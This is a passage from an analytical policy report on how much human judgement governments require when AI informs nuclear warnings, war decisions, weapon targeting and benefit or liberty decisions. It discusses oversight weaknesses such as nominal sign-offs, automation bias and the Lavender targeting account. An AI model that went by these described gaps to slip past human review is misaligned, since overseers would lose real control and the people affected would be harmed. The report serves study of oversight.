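The alarms are better evidence for having independent sources of information. Suppose a country's satellites produce 100 false alarms for every real attack they detect. A satellite alarm alone then has about a 1% chance of being real. Suppose also that radar confirms every real attack but only 1 in 1,000 false alarms. On average, radar would confirm one false alarm for every ten real attacks, so an alarm confirmed by radar has about a 91% chance of being real.

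That jump from 1% to 91% depends on the satellites and the radar making unrelated mistakes. If the same AI system interprets both, one flaw could make it wrongly detect missiles in both sets of data. In the worst case, the radar reading would add nothing and the chance would still be 1%, but the president would still be told that radar had confirmed the attack.

### What governments have promised

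Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much of the process they cover. Erskine and Miller describe most of the diplomatic statements. One of these is the Blueprint for Action, from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI. The US Congress also included a provision on AI in its annual defence act for fiscal 2025, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the latest proposal, a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026.

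| Commitment | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022, repeated in 2024 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy, which a president can change |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
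| Blueprint for Action, 2024, with support from 61 states | The same actions | Not binding |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Human judgement over critical decisions such as nuclear use; AI may help with early warning and communications | Law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI | Not binding |
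| Senate committee text, June 2026 | No AI in any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation | Proposal |

The Biden-Xi statement and the Senate text protect human control over only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it, which is a common criticism of such promises. The promise by the United States, Britain and France also covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, which must include at least some of the work of detecting and assessing an attack.

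The broader promise is vague. None of the three governments has said publicly which actions count as critical, and an officer who relays an AI system's assessment without seeing any sensor readings could satisfy the wording. The narrower Biden-Xi statement is easier to interpret, and China, which did not endorse the Blueprint, joined it. Russia has joined none of the three diplomatic statements.

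### Launching and targeting

The Senate committee's ban would put into law an idea that members of both parties proposed in 2023. It is stricter than the committee's rule for other weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that this rule would let AI help apply lethal force as long as people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the ban would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use, according to the Arms Control Association.

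This omission matters because a president can choose only from the responses presented. Suppose software prepares three plans for retaliation and leaves out a strike on only remote military bases, because it predicts that such a strike would not deter the enemy. The president might have preferred that plan but never hears of it. The Senate ban would still be satisfied, because the president makes the final decision. The reviewer at HMRC, whose screen offered only one button, had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

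A complete ban on AI in targeting might go too far, however. Planners have long used computers to calculate trajectories and allocate weapons, and a loose definition of AI could include that work. It would be more useful to require that human planners be able to explain and change every option, and add others. Gillibrand's bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), defines "high-consequence" AI to include any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, which covers early warning as well as the launch decision.

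The Senate ban is a clause in a defence bill that is not yet law, so it could still be changed or dropped. In July 2026 a motion to begin considering the bill won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 to pass, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 28 November, Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the final version. The midterm elections had made the bill's future more uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), with Democrats due to take control of both chambers and the parties divided over military spending and Iran.

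### The advice behind the decision

Even if Congress passes the ban and presidents obey it, a leader could still end up endorsing a computer's conclusions without being able to understand or check them, as Erskine and Miller worry. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, expects AI in nuclear command to make false alarms more likely and leave less time for judgement, so leaders might feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation.

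Outsiders can't easily test these predictions because governments keep the performance of their warning systems secret. AI might also reduce false alarms. A system that had learned to recognise sunlight on clouds could have prevented the one Petrov faced in 1983, and faster analysis could give the president an extra minute or two to decide. It therefore seems wrong to object to all uses of AI in early warning.

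The objection is much stronger where AI replaces independent checks. If software combines satellite and radar data into a single confidence score, the officers at NORAD should still be able to see each set of readings and talk to the people who operate the sensors. They should also have the authority to tell the president that they disagree with the software. Otherwise, if the software is wrong, the people in the chain can only pass on its mistake.

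The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends several safeguards for AI in systems close to nuclear weapons, including independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software. The tests seem the most valuable. An exercise could feed a false attack into the AI's assessment while leaving the radar readings normal, and record how many officers notice. Audit logs would help investigators learn from a false alarm but would be little use after a mistaken launch.

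AI could also weaken human control even if it is kept out of the command system. Erskine and Miller point out that better surveillance could help an enemy find mobile missiles, and better ocean sensors could help it find submarines. They don't expect AI to make a disarming first strike possible in the foreseeable future. But a president who fears losing the submarines has less reason to wait, and so less time to find out whether a warning is true. Protecting the weapons that could survive an attack may do as much to preserve human judgement as any rule about software.

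### The decision to go to war

Leaders considering a war usually have time to ask for evidence, hear from people who disagree and telephone the other side. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". That seems too confident, and they concede that their proposal is speculative. The evidence so far is mainly reported trials of software for predicting attacks and AI's existing role in analysing intelligence. But even the indirect role of analysing intelligence can influence what leaders believe about an enemy.

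In some situations, leaders could have no time to deliberate. Erskine and Miller describe automated defences that could start a war by responding to an apparent attack. In a scenario by Deeks, a contributor to their collection, an encounter escalates into war before any leader has considered whether to fight, partly because an autonomous underwater vehicle can't interpret a warning shot. The last real human decision was to let the vehicle use force without human approval, so a government that wants to keep the choice of whether to go to war must limit that permission before it deploys the vehicle.

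Advice to leaders raises a different problem. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a machine-learning model to estimate that a neighbouring country has an 80% chance of invading within a month, and gives the prime minister that figure. The prime minister has time to ask why, but the agency may be unable to explain it, and there have been too few comparable invasions to check whether the model's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. A human analyst might be no more accurate, but could name the troop movements or intercepted messages behind the estimate, and other analysts could then challenge that evidence.

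Asking several agencies may help less than it appears to. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect them to use different AI systems and sometimes give the president conflicting advice. They see this as an added difficulty, but disagreement could be useful as a sign that the evidence is uncertain. Agreement could be more dangerous if the agencies had bought similar models with the same flaw. As with the satellites and radar, several reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent.

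The contributors disagree about how AI advice would affect the people who receive it. Renic argues that relying on it would stop leaders from developing moral and political wisdom, including a sense of how tragic war is. Vold is more hopeful, and thinks software could help commanders picture a situation, make up for tiredness and concentrate on the most promising courses of action. Both could be right, because a shortlist helps an exhausted adviser, but the adviser may never discuss a diplomatic option that the software leaves off it. Most of these claims are arguments rather than experimental findings. Lushenko ran an experiment with senior US military personnel, but it measured what made them trust AI in strategic decisions, not whether AI improved the decisions.

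Human deliberation does not guarantee a good decision either. The American and British governments spent months preparing to invade Iraq in 2003, and they were wrong about its weapons of mass destruction. A British inquiry later found that ministers had presented the intelligence with a certainty that it did not justify. The inquiry could reach that finding because officials had left minutes, drafts and assessments showing who had claimed what. Logan, another contributor, warns that AI could leave gaps in such records, and proposes using rules of evidence from international criminal law to work out who was responsible when they are incomplete.

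International rules so far do little to keep the decision to go to war with people. The Political Declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023, concentrates on weapons and the law governing how armies fight. The Blueprint for Action also mentions the UN Charter, which restricts when states may use force, and the risk that AI will lower the threshold for conflict. But it makes no promise about the decision to go to war that is as specific as its promise on nuclear weapons. Governments deliberate about war in secret and are unlikely to let other countries regulate how they do it.

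National legislatures have a better chance. They could require officials who recommend a war to explain the case in their own words, identify any claim that depends on an AI system, and record who disagreed. Officials who could not make the case without citing an AI system's output would have to admit that before the war began.

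## How much human judgement must go into the use of military force?

Once a war has begun, commanders and soldiers make thousands of decisions about what and whom to attack. Governments agreed on most of the law governing those decisions before autonomous weapons were a practical concern. But the law requires every attacker to make certain judgements, and an army that uses a machine to select targets still has to find a way to make them.

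### What the law of war requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States never ratified it, but accepts that much the same basic rules bind every country. An attacker has three duties:

- Distinction. An attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian buildings.
- Proportionality. An attacker must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
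- Precautions. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different.

Judging whether a target is lawful is partly a matter of recognition, which software can do well. A camera and a trained model can probably pick out a rocket launcher parked next to a school. Other cases depend on context. A lorry is a military objective while it carries shells to the front, but normally not once it returns to carrying flour. Similarly, a soldier is no longer a lawful target after surrendering, and a civilian who starts shooting becomes one.

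Proportionality also involves a question of value that data alone cannot settle. Software could estimate that hitting the launcher would kill two civilians at 3 a.m. and forty at 11 a.m., but whether forty is "excessive" depends partly on what the launcher is about to be used for and whether the army could prevent that some other way.

The law does not settle exactly when a person must make these judgements. Gunners have long fired at places they cannot see, relying on what somebody else saw some minutes earlier. A commander can therefore judge in advance, but that judgement goes out of date. Suppose a commander carefully checks a stretch of road, finds only enemy vehicles on it, and releases a drone that will hit any vehicle it finds. Civilian cars turn up at random, about once every two hours. After the same careful check, the chance that a civilian car arrives during the drone's search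 is about 8% if it searches for ten minutes and about 95% if it searches for six hours.

Software that could reliably tell a family car from an army truck would make it safer to let a weapon search longer for targets. But for any given weapon, limits on time, area and type of target largely determine whether the commander's judgement still fits the facts when the weapon fires.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

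Directive 3000.09, the American policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", relies in practice mainly on testing, training and a review by senior officials. Whether a weapon needs the review depends on which Department of Defense category it falls into.

| Category | Who selects the target | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets; the weapon may track them, rank them and time the shot | No |
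| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects; an operator can step in and stop it | Yes, except when defending bases, ships or vehicles by hitting objects, not people |
| Other autonomous | The weapon selects, with no operator supervising | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects |

If a weapon needs the review, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator for further input. They also check that engineers have planned or carried out tests against an enemy trying to fool the weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

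None of this requires a person to approve each target (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By the counterfactual test, the commander decides whether to release the weapon but might not decide which vehicle or person it hits.

Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. One said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines weapons that need no further human intervention and explains how to get one approved. The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the United States has deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, but also no direct Pentagon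 statement ruling it out. As an example of the stricter practice, the American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The military could drop that practice without breaking the directive.

The line between the categories is also blurred. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A Just Security article gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets. If a human did, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior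 review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current version of the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. The directive is a weak limit on what the military may do. Its requirements for testing and operator training are more substantial, but they protect civilians only if the Pentagon has the staff to carry them out and is willing to take the time.

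### How American policy changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the armed forces decide what to fire at. It did not release the new text, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter says that in current systems a human initiates actions, and it foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals may require "completely autonomous systems".

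That would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. But the chapter is about the future and does not by itself authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official did not define "critical", and the promises on nuclear command have the same problem.

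President Trump then ordered a rewrite of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required yearly reviews after that. No new version had appeared in news coverage by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

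The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI, and accuses rival countries of using AI with little regard for human oversight.

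Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would reduce the risks to American troops and allies. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want weapons that work, but would like Congress to write into law the central role of humans in using force.

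Horowitz is probably right about the incentive, since no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side. But the incentive is weaker when the people harmed are foreign civilians, and the Pentagon's own checks look thin. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the survey points to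 a possible problem without showing how widespread it is.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving fast to buy and organise autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is mostly to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly.

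### The Senate committee's list

The Senate Armed Services Committee also tried to define human judgement more closely in the draft defence bill that would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions. As the Arms Control Association describes the text, a system must:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- include a fail-safe that returns it to manual control;
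- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The text would also turn the directive's review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses.

The list improves on "appropriate" because an inspector could check most of it. The records are especially valuable, since investigators would otherwise struggle to learn why a weapon selected a particular target. But most of the items describe equipment, and a weapon could have a screen, a stop button and a perfect log and still give its operator only two seconds to recognise a mistake. The bill would address this problem better if it also required tests showing that operators can stop bad attacks in the time they have.

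It would also need testers. The committee assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. In the same text, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it clearly did not intend to discourage them.

Even if Congress drops these provisions from the final bill, the idea may return, because the committee based its text largely on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

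### The case for letting weapons choose

Many officers and analysts think that requiring a human to approve every target would be a serious mistake. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out much of the military case against this requirement.

First, most drones need a radio link to their pilot. If the enemy jams the link or a hill blocks it, most of them crash or drift off course. In a war with heavy jamming, a weapon that must wait for a human's approval may be useless.

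Crews are also scarce and vulnerable. In Ukraine, it can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, to hit a target with one small drone. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Sending machines instead of people saves lives, and an army can send far more machines if each one does not need its own crew.

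Those numbers matter because Russia is already fighting on that scale. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine, 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. People cannot process information fast enough to fight on that scale. Russia also learns from every autonomous weapon it tries while its rivals deliberate.

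There is also a humanitarian argument against a strict rule. A frightened soldier may shoot first to stay alive, but a machine has no life to protect and can hold its fire until a threat is nearly certain. And if commanders can't send a precise autonomous drone, they may order an artillery barrage instead, which could kill many more civilians. A strict rule could then lead to more deaths on both sides and mainly benefit the armies that ignore it.

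This is a powerful case, but much of it supports delegating flying, navigation and tracking, not the choice of target. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected targets at Russian airfields on their screens, and the drones could then carry on if they lost the signal, as Just Security recounts. Operators can also steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam but which limits the drones' range.

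The evidence about autonomous combat is also not settled enough to support the argument. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, can find and attack targets by itself. CSIS describes it in one place as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but elsewhere writes that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they were autonomous. Nobody has published good figures on how often such weapons hit the wrong people.

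The case for delegation is strongest where the target is easy to recognise and few civilians are nearby. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by homing in on their signals. A radar that transmits like an air-defence radar probably is one, though a commander still has to consider who lives near it. The case is also strong for defending a ship against a salvo of missiles. It is weakest for attacks on individual people in towns, where the weapon would have to recognise surrender and injury, and tell a rifle from a shovel. Waiting for a human can have serious consequences in these attacks too, but it also gives the most protection.

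### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was an issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association.

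On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The military nevertheless used Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran, and in June Bloomberg still described the company as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks.

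The company asked for more than the government's rules require. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so "any lawful use" could include them.

The government argues that elected officials, not a private company, should decide how the country fights. A supplier that can switch off a tool during a war has a power that nobody voted to give it. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on without federal approval. It also directed them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

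Anthropic's argument is that a manufacturer knows things about its product's failures that the customer may not, and should be free to refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. Someone could accept both arguments. The government may be right to want suppliers that won't withdraw in wartime, and still be wrong to punish a company for saying its product isn't ready. Such punishment may lead other suppliers to keep quiet about faults in their own products.

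A contract is a poor place to settle how much human judgement the use of force needs. It binds one company, the public rarely sees it, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Congress could set the rule for every supplier and require evidence of reliability before deployment, which neither side's preferred contract would have guaranteed.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular kinds of weapon. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November, they agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument". According to Anews, a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

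The dispute over the wording was about whether to promise a treaty. The conference's chair had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, but some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the agreed text refers to "elaboration". Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reporting, describes resistance from the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding document, and has long held that existing law is sufficient. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and diplomats accused Russia of filibustering. Every member has to agree to a decision, so either country could have blocked a stronger result.

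The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapons and limits all others.

The first prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons. This follows closely from existing law, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether the harm will be excessive. It is hard to decide how much unpredictability is too much, since every weapon sometimes misses.

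The second would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. The Red Cross doubts that machines can distinguish active fighters from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it also objects in principle to letting a program decide who dies. The ban would be fairly easy to understand and would cover the cases where context matters most. It would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with three people inside, which critics may find inconsistent, but a tank is far easier to identify than a fighter in civilian clothes.

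Other governments prefer a looser standard. Britain's, from its 2022 policy on military AI, is "context-appropriate human involvement", which a person can provide by watching the weapon in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. The draft that the expert group was discussing in 2025 was more specific. Besides "context-appropriate human judgement and control", it listed measures such as limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon operates. These limits keep a commander's judgement from going out of date, and they would be worth having even in a non-binding document.

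In October, 163 countries backed a UN resolution calling for a negotiated instrument. They could write a treaty without the countries that object, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many of the largest military powers stayed out of both treaties, and they would probably stay out of this one.

### Software that only recommends

All these rules concern autonomous weapons. An army can instead have a decision-support system recommend targets and a person order an attack with an ordinary bomb, which keeps a human fully in the loop.

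In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. An internal check of a sample suggested that it was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

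The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check every target. The records that could settle the disagreement are secret.

If the officers' account is right, the human approval was worth very little. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that each target was male would catch only the women among them. The officer had the means and authority to refuse, but not the time or information to reach a different view. Yet neither of the Red Cross's prohibitions would apply, because a person approved each strike.

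CSIS wants the Pentagon to close part of this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This makes sense for software that directs a swarm, but it would not cover a program that only recommends targets, even if an officer approves them after a brief look. Lawmakers would also have to regulate the quality of the approval, for instance by requiring the officer to see the evidence behind a recommendation and record a reason for accepting it.

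The question is urgent because such software is spreading. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

It can be hard to work out what part such software played in a strike. Early in the 2026 war, for example, American forces hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS also mentions reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war.

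Neither report establishes that AI selected the school, or that anyone relied on AI when approving that strike. Old data could also have misled a human planner working with paper maps. It is reasonable to ask about the pace of the campaign, since 1,000 attacks in a day averages one every 86 seconds. But many teams would have worked in parallel, and they may have prepared the targets long before.

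Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. If the school appeared on a public map, such a check could have raised a warning. The warning would have saved the children only if somebody had the time to review it and the authority to stop the strike.

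## What must a human do in decisions on liberty, benefits and legal status?

Officials who detain people, stop their benefits or decide whether they may stay in a country work under newer rules than soldiers do, and people they harm can often take them to court. But while some of these rules require a person to take part in each decision, others require only that somebody could step in.

### When a score counts as the decision

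Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit would normally have such an effect. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. An agency can have an official approve whatever the software produces and then argue that a human took part. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

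A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Software had produced OQ's score, and the score affected her significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The court therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency that understood the score would not have to explain it to OQ, and the lender would be unable to.

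Governments often divide work in the same way, with one office or contractor producing a fraud score and a caseworker elsewhere acting on it. After SCHUFA, the caseworker's signature does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. It is hard to know how far the ruling reaches, because the court put no figure on "strongly" and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A caseworker who agrees with 95% of scores might be copying them, or might have studied every file and found the scores were good.

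The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, would be stricter, though it does not claim to be interpreting the law. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating by itself wherever officials rely heavily on its recommendations. One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still chose between charging a suspect and offering a rehabilitation programme, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the rating. It gives no figure for how often they did so, so the tool's actual influence is uncertain.

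A fully automated decision is lawful under the GDPR if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The last exception matters most here, because governments write the laws. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law might authorise. The safeguards must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. A government could therefore automate benefit refusals by statute, provided that claimants could have a person intervene afterwards.

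### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on these decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act permits many more such decisions than before but restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most others, an organisation may let software decide if it tells the person affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and has a human intervene if they ask.

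Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The change gives agencies less reason to pretend that a human decided, but the person affected has to notice a mistake and complain, often after their payments have stopped.

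The Act does little to define "meaningful". It requires people to consider how far profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person) led to the decision. It also lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify kinds of cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use that power to make a weak review count as meaningful.

Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is much more specific ("ADM" is automated decision-making). It expects the human to:

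- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must do this for every person, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, because nobody has looked at the other cases, and designing the software doesn't count. The organisation should record how the human took part.

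When the ICO looked at recruitment software, it found that employers can easily fall short of meaningful human involvement. Most employers it spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions. In a case study in its *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager studies the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

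A benefits office could make the same mistake by examining borderline claims carefully but quickly refusing those that software marks as hopeless. The claimants who most needed human review would then be the least likely to get it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automation to detect fraud, so the quality of that involvement matters.

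One weakness of the British test is that the ICO does not think a system makes a "decision" if it merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That makes sense for cards, but a simple rule can be wrong about thousands of people. HMRC's rule about 12 weeks' absence could arguably fall outside the test for this reason, although the ICO lists refusing a benefit among the decisions with legal effect.

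The Act is also looser for the police and intelligence services. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a process is not "entirely" automated if it includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody takes it.

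The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026. The guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the guidance, notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

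Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in public administration, policing and migration. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

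*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. Many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a capable person at the switch. Neither guarantees that anyone thinks about a particular family, because an official can give the required signature without reading the file, and a supervisor can watch a system attentively all day without opening one.

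Baum and Laux also warn that one person may have both roles. A caseworker who approves individual claims, for example, is badly placed to notice that the software has started making the same mistake across the country. Agencies would do better to give the job of spotting such mistakes to someone who sees the overall figures.

It is unclear how regulators will check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects methods to range from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that there is a stop button and a training certificate, but not whether the overseer would recognise a wrongful refusal.

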